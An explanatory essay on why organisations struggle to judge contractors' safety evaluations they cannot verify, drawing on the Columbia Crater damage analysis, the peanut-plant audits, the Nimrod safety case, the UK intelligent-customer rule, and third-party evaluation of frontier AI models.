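# Relying on a contractor's safety evaluation without the expertise to verify it

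## Who relies on whose evaluation, and what they cannot check

Organisations that must decide whether something is safe often pay someone else to find out. A food company may need to know whether a supplier's factory is clean, and an AI company may need to know whether its model could help somebody make a weapon. They usually hire a contractor because their own staff lack the expertise to do the evaluation. Their staff therefore also can't tell from reading the report whether the work was done well, yet the organisation has to act on it. A careless report can have the same headings and favourable conclusion as a careful one.

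Most of the roles appear in a house purchase. A couple pay a surveyor to inspect a new house before they sign. The couple are the *sponsor* because they commission the evaluation and base their decision on it. The builder is a *contractor*, an outside organisation paid to supply a product, an analysis or an evaluation. The surveyor, also a contractor, is the *evaluator*, the party that carries out the safety evaluation. If the couple had accepted the builder's own certificate instead, the builder would also have been the evaluator. The bank that lends against the house after reading the survey is a *relying party* because it acts on an evaluation it did not commission.

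If the surveyor approves a house with sinking foundations, that is a *false pass*, a favourable result for an unsafe system. Nobody protests at a false pass, so the couple may not hear about it. Condemning a sound house is the opposite mistake. It costs money, but the couple will probably hear about it because the builder will protest.

### Validation and extrapolation

An evaluator's method deserves trust only to the extent that someone has compared its results with reality, which is called *validation*. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), first written after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for the model's intended uses. The definition specifies intended uses because a model can be accurate enough for one use and useless for another. NASA distinguishes validation from verification,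 which checks only whether the model follows its own specification, so a verified model can still describe the world wrongly.

A method's *validated range* is the set of conditions in which its results have agreed with reality. NASA calls this the "domain of validation", the region of inputs for which a model's responses compare favourably with the data or knowledge they are checked against. Using a method outside this range is *extrapolation*.

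Blood pressure monitors show how easily this happens. The standard cuff supplied with most home monitors fits arms 22 to 32 centimetres round. According to *Attention to blood pressure cuff sizes is important*, an analysis of Australian adults' arm measurements, that cuff is unsuitable for 48.3% of them and for 59.7% of those with hypertension. The monitor may still give a reading with the wrong cuff. According to *Home blood pressure monitoring* (2021), a position paper by specialists, the reading is usually too high if the cuff is too small and too low if it is too large. A child with high blood pressure, measured with an adult's cuff, can therefore get a normal reading, which is a false pass. The position paper calls for separate validation of each cuff size for automatic monitors, because the cuff is itself the sensor.

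NASA has a further term for the widest bounds within which a model produces results, and notes that people can extrapolate beyond the validated domain while staying inside those bounds. Results from between the two boundaries are a problem for the sponsor because they look like any others, with the same units and as many decimal places. Such a result may be right, but nobody has evidence that it is, or knows how large the error might be and in which direction.

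### Three arrangements

*Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the American standards agency NIST, sorts evaluations by who does the testing. A first party is the supplier, a second party is the buyer or user, and a third party is an independent body with no interest in the deal. Government has a separate role where regulation is involved. For a sponsor without expertise, who commissioned the work and who will act on it matter just as much, and three arrangements cover most cases.

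In the simplest case, a sponsor relies on a contractor to evaluate the contractor's own product. The contractor knows the product better than anyone, but it is also reporting on its own work. NASA was in this position in 2003, when it relied on its contractor's estimate of the damage to Columbia.

Alternatively, the sponsor hires a separate evaluator to check the contractor, as the couple did with their surveyor. This evaluator answers to the party that bears the risk, but generally knows less about the product than the contractor does and depends on the contractor for access and records.

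In other cases, the company that makes the product hires the evaluator, and others rely on the report. Peanut Corporation of America, which sold peanut ingredients to food manufacturers, hired a Kansas firm, AIB International, to audit its plants. AIB rated the Georgia and Texas plants "superior" in 2008. Kellogg's chief executive later testified to Congress that Kellogg had relied on AIB's positive audits of the Georgia plant in 2007 and 2008, Supermarket News reported. Nestlé, by contrast, had sent its own auditors to Peanut Corporation's facilities in 2002 and 2006 and had rejected it as a supplier. By the time of the hearing in March 2009, a salmonella outbreak that investigators traced to Peanut Corporation's products had made at least 691 people ill, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009).

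### Who lacks the expertise in AI

All three arrangements occur in AI. A public agency that buys an AI system based on the developer's own tests has let a contractor evaluate itself, and may later be unable to account for the system at all. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency depended on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its own algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general asked for that data, the agency failed to supply it completely, credibly or on time, which weakened the audits.

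Some checks are also done by people who answer to the buyer or the public. The British and American governments each have an institute that tests AI models before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tests found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that third-party evaluation can support procurement decisions, check developers' claims and increase public trust.

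For the most capable models, though, the developer usually invites or pays the evaluator, as Peanut Corporation did. This also applies to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to admitting to their laboratories. According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers largely control what the evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how the results are interpreted.

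Unlike the usual sponsor who cannot follow a contractor's work, an AI company often knows far more than its evaluator about the thing being tested, because it trained the model and holds the records. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of how its member companies use outside assessors, says that internal teams know their systems deeply, but that outside help may be most useful in highly specialised or classified areas, where the companies may lack the data or the expertise. Biological weapons and nuclear security are the obvious examples. A software company can see that its model answered a question about growing a pathogen, but may have nobody who can judge whether the answer would work. It has to rely on a biologist for that judgement, while the biologist has to trust what the company says about which version of the model is being tested and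 which safeguards are switched on.

The party with neither kind of knowledge is usually the regulator, the hospital or bank that buys the model, or the member of the public who uses it. There are many such parties. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said that their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Few such organisations have staff who could evaluate a leading model, and they rarely have the information from the developer that an evaluation would need. Publishing more information would give them only limited help. Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Buyers also cannot easily compare different evaluators' reports because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, there are no technical standards for these evaluations and assessors design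 them differently.

### The method's limits and the evaluator's motives

A report can mislead in two ways. The evaluator may have used a method where nobody had validated it, or the evaluator may have had a reason to report favourably. An old definition from financial auditing keeps them apart. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, quote it from a 1981 paper by DeAngelo: the quality of an audit is the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Written out for a safety evaluation of a system that has a serious defect, it is

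P(discovers and reports) = P(discovers) × P(reports, given that it has discovered)

The method largely determines what share of defects the evaluator finds, and the evaluator's motives bear most directly on what share it reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method finds half of all serious defects and the evaluator reports 80% of what it finds. The sponsor hears of 40% of the defects, and the other 60% become false passes. If the evaluator were perfectly honest and independent, the sponsor would hear of 50%. Conflict-of-interest rules cannot raise that figure further, because an honest evaluator still finds only what its method can detect.

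The factors are not wholly separate, because an evaluator that would rather not find a defect can choose a weak test or stop early, which lowers the chance of finding one. Kalkar and colleagues point out that bias can affect which evidence experts pursue and what they notice, even when they don't intend to deceive. Good motives mostly can't raise the chance of discovery, however, because they don't widen the range over which a test has been validated.

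Kalkar and colleagues stress that applying a method properly does not show that the method can support the conclusion. For example, a test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon may cover only factual questions and omit help with multi-step planning, a gap that the Frontier Model Forum wants reviewers to look for. A competent biologist with no stake in the result could run such a test correctly, report every score truthfully, and still pass a model that should have failed.

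Extrapolation in AI can also happen when the system changes after the evaluation, because a developer updates the model or a customer connects it to new tools. Kalkar and colleagues want every finding limited to an "evaluation boundary" that specifies, among other things, the version, the permitted uses and the operating environment. They also want a fresh review when the developer releases a new version. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate when it was made can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. A hospital that relies on a six-month-old report on an earlier version is extrapolating, probably without knowing it.

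After the peanut case, people disagreed about whether the audit failed because of the auditor's motives or its methods. Bart Stupak, who chaired the congressional subcommittee, blamed an "obvious and inherent conflict of interest", as 6abc reported. According to Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around*, he also said that auditors whom the company was not paying had reached completely different conclusions. But the same article describes AIB's audit as a standard check of manufacturing practices that cost about $1,000. This suggests a problem with the method, because a short general inspection may miss contamination even if the inspector is honest. AIB's side of the story, also in Food Engineering, adds that AIB scored the Georgia plant 910 out of 1,000 in March 2008 and that a second audit firm gave it 91 out of 100 a month later. The similar scores make it less likely that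 one lenient firm explains everything, but they don't show that the plant was clean, since both auditors could have missed the same problems or had the same incentive. Nestlé's rejection doesn't show whether motive or method was to blame either, because both the auditor and the company paying for the audit were different.

A sponsor has to ask different questions about failures of method and failures of motive. For method, it needs to ask in which conditions anybody has compared the results with reality, and whether the present case falls among them. For motive, it needs to ask who chose the evaluator, who pays, and who could soften the report or hold it back. The sponsor needs both sets of answers because an evaluator with no financial conflict can still use a method outside its validated range, and one with extensive validation data can still leave out its worst result. Brundage and colleagues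 observe that public information about AI models rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, shows whether the conclusions generalise, or reveals whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

### Why the buyer may never find out

Buyers usually find out when they have chosen badly, but with expert services they often cannot. Economists call such services *credence goods* because the buyer has to take their quality on trust even after paying. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) credits Darby and Karni with adding the category in 1973 and uses car repair as its standard example. The customer can see whether the car runs, but if it does, he cannot tell whether it needed the new engine he paid for or only an adjustment. The seller can do too little, do too much, or charge for work he never did.

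Some sellers take advantage of customers who cannot check their advice. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews a Swiss experiment in which one patient, who needed no dental treatment, visited 180 dentists. Fifty, or 27.8%, recommended treatment. The researchers could count the bad advice only because they already knew the patient needed no treatment, which an ordinary patient would not know.

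The danger with a safety evaluation is that the evaluator does too little, which is harder to detect than in a car repair. A poorly repaired car soon breaks down again, but an unsafe system may run for years without an accident. If a system has a 1% chance of causing an accident in any year, it has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). During that time, the sponsor sees the same results whether or not the evaluation was thorough.

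In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the market can keep experts honest through either liability or verifiability, given some further assumptions. Liability prevents the expert from supplying a cheap service when the customer needs an expensive one. It is weak for safety evaluations because the failure that would expose the evaluator is rare and may come late. Verifiability means that the customer can confirm which service he received, for instance by asking the mechanic for the old part. A sponsor can do something similar by demanding the test records. That stops an evaluator from billing for tests it never ran, but the sponsor still does not know whether the tests were the right ones. The model addresses this problem by setting prices so that the expert earns the same profit whichever service he recommends and gains nothing by recommending the wrong one.

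All of this assumes an expert who knows what the customer needs and may be tempted to hide it. An evaluator that extrapolates in good faith does not know this either. It believes its own report, so better incentives and closer scrutiny of its honesty will not reveal the mistake.

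## How the damage estimate for Columbia went outside the model's validated range

The space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during the launch on 16 January. While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers estimated the damage and wrongly concluded that the shuttle could land safely. They had used a model far outside its validated range and inferred more from its past results than those results could support. The error is hard to explain as an attempt to please the customer, since the same engineers were worried enough to ask for photographs of the wing.

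The main account of the case is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which followed an inquiry of nearly seven months. NASA sponsored the shuttle work, its contractor United Space Alliance ran most shuttle operations, and Boeing, working under United Space Alliance, supplied the damage calculation.

### The strike and the team that assessed it

The shuttle climbed to orbit attached to a large tank of very cold liquid propellant. Foam covered the tank to stop ice forming on it. About 82 seconds after lift-off, a large piece of foam came off near the struts joining the tank to the shuttle and hit the left wing. NASA's photo analysts spotted the strike on film the next morning, but they had no clear view of the impact. Of the three camera sites that might have seen it, one lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus and the third showed only the top of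 the wing.

The damage from the foam depended on which part of the heat shield it hit. Light, fragile tiles covered the underside of the wing, and curved panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a much tougher composite, covered its front edge. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later concluded that the foam broke through the front edge near panel 8, and that superheated air entered there during re-entry and melted the wing's aluminium structure.

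Engineers from NASA, United Space Alliance and Boeing formed a Debris Assessment Team, chaired by Rodney Rocha of NASA and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance. Boeing's analysts worked through a holiday weekend and estimated that the debris measured either 20 × 20 × 2 inches or 20 × 16 × 6 inches, and that it struck at about 750 feet per second and at an angle below 20 degrees. The Board found these estimates "remarkably accurate", but the team ran into trouble when it tried to work out the damage.

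### The Crater equation

For the damage, Boeing used Crater, an equation that predicts how deep a piece of debris will dig into a tile:

p = 0.0195 × d × (L/d)^0.45 × (V − V*)^(2/3) × ρP^0.27 ÷ (ρT^(1/6) × ST^(1/4))

- p is the depth of penetration.
- L and d are the length and diameter of the piece of foam.
- ρP is the density of the foam, and ρT the density of the tile.
- V is the part of the foam's velocity at right angles to the tile's surface.
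- V* is the velocity at which the foam starts to break through the tile's coating.
- ST is the compressive strength of the tile, its resistance to crushing.
- 0.0195 is an empirical constant, which comes from test results and not from theory.

Crater's predicted penetration depth is proportional to d × (L/d)^0.45, where d is the foam's diameter and L is its length. This simplifies to L^0.45 × d^0.55. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling every dimension of the foam doubles the predicted depth. The largest cylinders in the tests behind Crater were 3/8 inch across and 3 inches long. For Columbia, the analysis treated the foam as a cylinder 6 inches across and 20 inches long. With everything else equal, the predicted depth increases by a factor of (20/3)^0.45 × (6/0.375)^0.55, or about 10.8. The larger cylinder has roughly 1,700 times the volume of the smaller one, and no test had checked whether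 a piece that much larger would penetrate only about 11 times as deep.

The angle of impact also matters, because only the perpendicular part of the velocity contributes to the damage. The Board put the angle at about 5 degrees for a strike on the tiles and closer to 20 degrees on the curved front edge. At 750 feet per second, the perpendicular velocity is about 65 feet per second on the tiles (750 × sin 5°) and about 257 on the edge (750 × sin 20°). Below a certain threshold, an impact does little damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003), an independent analysis by the Southwest Research Institute, simulated a one-inch cube of foam hitting a tile at 700 feet per second. The cube did no damage at 15 degrees but left a crater at 23 degrees. The team wanted photographs because a few degrees could determine whether the foam caused damage, and the angle depended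 on exactly where it had struck.

Crater was based on a 1966 equation for micrometeoroid impacts on Apollo spacecraft. That equation was derived for metal by multiple regression, a statistical way of fitting a formula to data. Engineers adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. A formula fitted by regression can match its data closely and still give wrong predictions outside the range of those data.

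The test data were also limited. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers ran ice tests in 1978 and foam tests in 1979 and 1999, using projectiles no larger than 3 cubic inches. They tested only single tiles, never groups of tiles as installed on the shuttle. They didn't test larger projectiles because nobody believed that larger debris could hit the shuttle. That belief was hard to defend by 1999, because NASA had records of larger pieces of foam coming off the same part of the tank, one of 19 by 12 inches in 1983 and one of 26 by 10 inches in 1992.

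Engineers normally used Crater on launch day to judge whether small debris, such as ice from the tank, would be dangerous. It could produce results quickly, but nobody had used it during a flight before Columbia's. More general computer codes could handle larger projectiles, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them because checking their results against tests took time.

### Two tables of limits

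The Board set out the conditions of the tests beside those of the Columbia analysis:

| Condition | Tests | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Length | up to 1 inch | about 20 inches |
| Size of cylinder | up to 3/8 inch across, 3 inches long | 6 inches across, 20 inches long |
| Size of block | up to 3 × 1 × 1 inches | 6 × 10 × 20 inches |
| Type of tile | LI-900 | LI-900 and LI-2200 |
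| Shape | cylinder | block |

The table is slightly inconsistent, since it gives a maximum length of one inch but lists cylinders and blocks three inches long. Still, the foam clearly had far more volume than anything tested, about 400 times that of the largest test piece. The team thought the mismatch was worse at the time, because the larger of its two size estimates was 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times the tested volume.

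A second table gives the limits for the quantities in the equation:

| Quantity | Applicable range | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| L/d | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| L | no limit given | about 20 inches |
| Foam density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| d | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| V | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second |

(The 700 looks like the foam's total speed, because the perpendicular part would have been much smaller.)

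In this table, only the diameter is out of range, and only by a factor of three. Someone who checked the analysis against this table alone could have called it mostly within limits. The same piece of foam is much further out of range in the first table because volume grows with the cube of a piece's dimensions. The ratio L/d doesn't depend on size, so a pencil and a tree trunk can have the same ratio. The equation's limits would allow a cylinder 2 inches across and 40 inches long, with a volume of about 126 cubic inches, 42 times the largest volume tested.

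The first table is the better guide because it records what people actually did, which is closer to what NASA's later modelling standard calls the domain of validation. A sponsor that asks only whether the inputs are within the equation's limits may get a true answer and still not learn how far the analysis goes beyond the evidence.

### How "conservative" became a reason for comfort

Crater predicted that the foam would dig deeper than the tile's thickness, which would have exposed the aluminium skin to the heat of re-entry and might have led to a burn-through.

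The team discounted the result for two reasons. In the tests with small projectiles, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the engineers measured, so they regarded it as a "conservative" tool. Crater also did not account for the dense layer at the bottom of each tile, which is much stronger than the rest, and the engineers judged that the foam would have stopped there. In Boeing's slides of 23 January, *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact*, Parker, Chao and colleagues (2003) stated that the dense layer would remain even in the worst case.

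Crater did leave out the dense layer, but nobody had tested whether that layer would stop a piece of foam that big. The argument that Crater was conservative was even weaker. A model that overestimates damage in the cases where it has been tested can underestimate it in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Crater predicted twice the true depth for the small cylinder. Its prediction grows 10.8-fold between the small cylinder and the large one. If the true depth grew 25-fold, Crater's prediction for the large cylinder would be about 14% too low (2 × 10.8 ÷ 25 ≈ 0.86). The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that Crater's predictions exceed the actual damage inside its validated limits, but that its precision outside them is unknown.

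Boeing's own slides contained grounds for doubt. On one slide, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced, Boeing reported that Crater had significantly overpredicted penetration of the tile's coating. Boeing also warned there that foam could cause significant damage once it was through the coating, and that small variations in energy could then make a large difference. So the evidence that Crater was conservative mostly concerned whether foam would break the surface, but the team needed to know what would happen after it did.

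Foam strikes on earlier flights gave the team's assessment some support. The large piece of foam that came off in 1992 left a gouge in the tiles 9 inches long and only half an inch deep, and Columbia landed safely. Calvin Schomburg, a NASA engineer whom managers treated as their tile expert, cited such cases and expected a similar outcome. Because these strikes happened on real flights and at the right scale, they were arguably better evidence about tiles than Crater was. But there were very few of them, their angles and points of impact differed, and they provided no evidence about the front edge.

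The accident did not settle whether the team was right about the tiles, because the foam had hit the wing's leading edge. But the engineers' reasoning can still be criticised. They explained away an alarming result from Crater as conservatism, though they would presumably have accepted a reassuring one. If they were going to dismiss any prediction of deep damage this way, they could not have learned of a danger by running the model.

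### The wing edge

The team gave the wing's front edge much less attention. *STS-107 Debris Impacting Orbiter Wing* (Ortiz, Green and colleagues, 2003), Boeing's preliminary study of the debris's path, predicted a hit on the tiles of the lower surface. In the wider analysis that the Board describes, the debris hit tile in 12 of 15 scenarios and the front edge in only one, at an angle of 21 degrees.

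For the one scenario in which foam hit the wing's leading edge, at 21 degrees, the analysts used a different equation, similar to Crater. Engineers had calibrated it in 1984 by firing ice cylinders, 0.875 inch across and 3.75 inches long, at reinforced carbon-carbon, to help designers decide how thick to make the panels. The equation predicted penetration at angles above 15 degrees, so it too predicted damage. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that it would not penetrate the panels at angles up to 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but nobody analyzed the leading edge further.

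The foam that hit Columbia weighed about 1.67 pounds, more than 20 times as much as a solid ice cylinder of the size used in the 1984 tests, which weighs about 0.07 pounds. The argument from density would be reasonable for two pieces of the same size, but the analysts had no measurements of how far the foam's extra weight offset its lower density. Parker and colleagues stated on their slides that no test data existed for foam against these panels.

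After the accident, the Board had the Southwest Research Institute use a nitrogen-powered gun to fire blocks of foam, each about 19 × 11.5 × 5.5 inches, at panels that had flown on other shuttles. The testers raised the impact angle by three degrees to account for the foam's spin.

The first real panel tested, number 6, came from the shuttle Discovery. Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, gave the foam's speed as 768 feet per second and its angle as 20 degrees. The foam made a 5.5-inch crack but no hole, and the Board thought this damage alone would probably not have let in enough hot air to do serious harm. To that extent, the result fits the team's judgement about angles up to 21 degrees. However, the neighbouring panels were fibreglass, and the damage might have been worse with real ones.

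The testers then fired a 1.67-pound block at panel 8, which came from the shuttle Atlantis and had real panels beside it. The block hit at 777 feet per second and an angle of 25.1 degrees, turned so that a whole edge struck at once, and made a hole about 16 by 17 inches. It carried about 15,700 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, whereas NASA's original specification required the heat shield to withstand only 0.006 foot-pounds.

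The two shots differed in the panel, its neighbours and the orientation of the foam as well as in the angle, so they do not show which difference turned a crack into a hole. The team had still left itself little room for error, because it had declared the edge safe at exactly the angle of its only edge scenario, when modest changes in the impact could be fatal.

### Who ran the model

The Boeing engineer who ran Crater was certified to use it and had formal training from senior colleagues in Houston, but he had used it only twice before. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that he had reservations about applying it to such a large piece of foam, but he did not consult the more experienced engineers at Boeing's site in Huntington Beach, California.

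Before Columbia's final mission, Boeing's engineers in Huntington Beach had performed or overseen every Crater analysis. Boeing finished moving the work to Houston in January 2003, and Columbia's flight was the first without their direct involvement. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA's shuttle programme had predicted in October 2002 that the move would raise the risk to missions until the end of 2003, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. NASA and United Space Alliance drew up a transition plan but did not fully carry it out.

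The Board's report is somewhat divided on how much the training was to blame. One chapter calls it uneven, while another says interviews suggested it was of high quality and adequate in length. The report's more specific criticism is that the Houston group had not yet developed the senior team's understanding of the model and, partly because of contractual arrangements, did not make full use of that team's experience. Someone can know how to enter a diameter and a velocity without knowing when the result is meaningless. The Houston engineer seems to have suspected that his result was meaningless, but no procedure led him to call the senior team in California.

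NASA would have seen little difference, because a certified operator at the same company ran the calculation with the same tool. A sponsor that had approved Crater because of past work might not have realised that the people who did that work were no longer involved.

### How the caveats disappeared

The engineers disclosed that they had gone outside the tests, but only at the bottom of a slide titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". There they compared the 1,920 cubic inches of foam with the 3 cubic inches in the tests. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information whose analysis appears in the Board's report, thought a better title would have been "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

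On 24 January, contractor engineers presented their findings to Don McCormack, who managed the room of engineers supporting the mission. They covered five scenarios, with a sixth still unfinished. They stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit, and that they were using Crater on a piece hundreds of times larger than those in Boeing's data. They concluded that their analysis, though limited, did not show a threat to the flight.

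An hour later, McCormack summarised this for the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of the flight, chaired by Linda Ham. He had no charts, and the discussion took about three minutes. The transcript shows that he told the managers there was a lot of uncertainty about the size of the debris, where it had hit and the angle. He introduced Crater as the engineers' "official evaluation tool", a phrase that also appears in Boeing's slides. He left out the comparison with the tests, so the managers did not hear the warning about Crater's limits.

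The missing doubt, about the Crater model itself, was more important than the doubt about its inputs. A team that is unsure about the foam's size or angle can try several values, and here all five scenarios came out as safe. But they all depended on Crater. If Crater was unreliable for large pieces of foam, the agreement between scenarios was very weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. Managers who heard only about the uncertain inputs could reasonably have thought that the engineers had dealt with the uncertainty by running several cases.

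McCormack also told the meeting that he saw no problem if the foam had hit the front edge. He did not mention that this view rested on ice tests and a judgement about density. Ham asked whether the damage would be only a "turnaround" issue, meaning repairs between flights, and McCormack said it would. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, nobody asked a technical question or requested a written paper, and the official minutes did not mention the debris.

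The managers had made up their minds before the meeting. Late the previous evening, a flight director had e-mailed Columbia's commander and pilot that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

### Did NASA lack expertise, or did its managers not ask?

One explanation is that NASA had contracted out so much work that it could no longer judge the results. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's findings give this view considerable support. After NASA adopted a single main contract for shuttle operations in 1996, experienced engineers changed jobs and less experienced ones moved into management. NASA gave up tens of thousands of mandatory inspection points and much of its own safety expertise. The Board concluded that the contract had eroded NASA's in-house engineering capability and made the agency more reliant on United Space Alliance and its subcontractors to find and solve problems.

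The managers relied on Schomburg, who knew about tiles but was not an expert on reinforced carbon-carbon. Neither he nor the managers clearly distinguished the two materials, so his confidence about the tiles seems to have carried over to the carbon-carbon.

NASA had engineers who understood the problem. The Board judged that the Debris Assessment Team was well led and "had the right expertise". On 21 January, eleven days before the accident, the NASA engineer Rocha e-mailed his superiors that, without better photographs, there would always be large uncertainties, including in "applicability/extrapolation" of old test data. The next day Ham asked whether foam was too light to cause dangerous damage. Lambert Austin, who headed systems integration for the shuttle, answered "NO" and listed the front-edge panels among the critical areas.

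The handling of requests for images is the best evidence that managers failed to use the knowledge they had. Engineers and managers made three requests for pictures of Columbia in orbit, which would have required the military's help. On 22 January the military began to plan for this, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Ham had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and they had told her that nobody did. She later said she had not known that the team wanted them, but the Board notes that she never asked the team.

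The engineers then heard that they would have to show a "mandatory need" for pictures of the damage. This meant showing that the damage might be dangerous, but they needed the pictures to establish that it was. Engineers normally have to prove that a flight is safe. These engineers had to prove that it was unsafe, and they could not use their model to prove either.

According to one person's notes, Ham also said that nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. NASA studied this after the accident at the Board's request and found that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been challenging but feasible if managers had confirmed the damage before the seventh day of the flight. A better damage estimate in the first week could therefore have left time for a rescue attempt.

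Engineers also accepted the wrong conclusion, so the failure was not simply a matter of managers ignoring what engineers knew. On 26 January Rocha, after talking to Boeing's analysts, reviewed and accepted the last scenario, which also relied on Crater, and reported that it showed no threat to the flight. The next day a NASA engineering manager called in Rocha and several others and asked whether they agreed with the completed analyses. They all said yes, although they knew that most of the structural engineers still wanted photographs. At least one manager did ask the engineers, then, but it would have been more useful to ask whether anyone had tested the model on foam of this size.

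The failure to ask how large the test pieces had been explains more of what happened than a general lack of expertise does. NASA's managers did not need to understand impact physics to ask this, and the answer was on Boeing's slide. Expertise mattered more for recognizing that the model's record of overpredicting damage from 3 cubic inches of foam gave no assurance about 1,200. Boeing's engineers in Huntington Beach were probably best placed to explain that, and NASA had already identified their absence from the work as a risk.

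## Keeping enough expertise to commission and accept the work

British nuclear regulators use the term *intelligent customer* for an organisation that knows enough to question its contractors and judge their answers. A company that runs a nuclear site buys much of its engineering from outside, sometimes including the analysis meant to show that the site is safe. The company stays responsible for safety whoever does the work, so the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects it to keep enough competent people to control what it buys.

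### The intelligent customer rule

ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, lists what an intelligent customer has to be able to do:

- recognise where and when it needs work done
- specify that work
- understand and set suitable standards for it
- supervise and control it
- review the result and decide whether to accept it

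Suppose a site has a pump that must keep running after an earthquake. The operator first has to realise that the pump needs checking, perhaps because a new survey has raised the estimate of how hard the ground could shake. It then has to tell the contractor how much shaking to assume and what would count as failure. During the work, it has to notice if the contractor is analysing an older design of the pump. At the end, it has to decide whether the report answers the question. The operator can do all this without employing anyone who could calculate the stresses in the pump's casing.

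ONR also quotes a shorter definition from the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which an intelligent customer can specify the scope and standard of a product or service and later assess whether what it received meets the specification. The British definition adds supervising the work and recognising the need for it. Recognising the need matters a great deal for safety, because a sponsor could check every report against its specification and still have no report on a hazard that nobody thought of.

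ONR expects the company to have a written policy on the intelligent customer role and to make the role part of its ordinary management. The people who hold the role must know that they do and be competent for the particular work they oversee. The company has to identify their posts in its *nuclear baseline*, a record of the staff and skills it needs to operate safely, and plan for any of these people leaving or being absent for months. The board is the ultimate intelligent customer, and ONR considers it good practice to train board members for this. Oversight can be lighter where the work matters less for safety.

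Inspectors look for evidence that people actually carried out the role. For selected jobs, the company should be able to explain how it decided it needed outside expertise, where the specification came from, why it chose that contractor and how it concluded the result was good enough.

The guide gives the example of a *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If contractors write one, the company must be able to tell whether they are qualified, whether their method is appropriate and whether they used the right data and assumptions. It must also understand the limitations of the analysis and be able to challenge it. Its own staff should be able to lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator. This is a good test because a manager who has only skimmed the report will struggle to answer follow-up questions. But ONR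 accepts that the company may not know enough to do the detailed analysis itself.

ONR offers little evidence that the rule prevents accidents. Its guide lists several events that decisions about contractors directly contributed to, including the Buncefield oil depot fire of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010, but does not show that an intelligent customer would have prevented them. A company could also satisfy much of the guide on paper. When Britain's Ministry of Defence commissioned a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, it had a safety management plan, a project team and an independent adviser, but it still accepted the safety case unfinished.

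### Who read the Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and Safety Cases*).

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary (reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*) traces the fire on XV230 to fuel that probably overflowed during refuelling and touched an air duct that was very hot. Manufacturers had created the danger in stages by fitting the original duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

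This should have been found during the preparation of the Nimrod safety case. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built and modified the aircraft, did the first two phases, and the Ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. The independent adviser was QinetiQ, a defence technology company that had grown out of the Ministry's research agency. The work ran from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

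BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The Review put hazard H73, the fire hazard from the hot duct, in both groups, so between 40% and 70% of the hazards were unfinished in at least one respect. For many of them, BAE Systems had made only vague recommendations for further work. At handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that it had completed the task, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not tell its customer how much it had left undone.

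The customer could have found out by reading the reports. But the project team had put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision, and it signed without reading the reports carefully or checking them in any other way. QinetiQ signed without reading any of them. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

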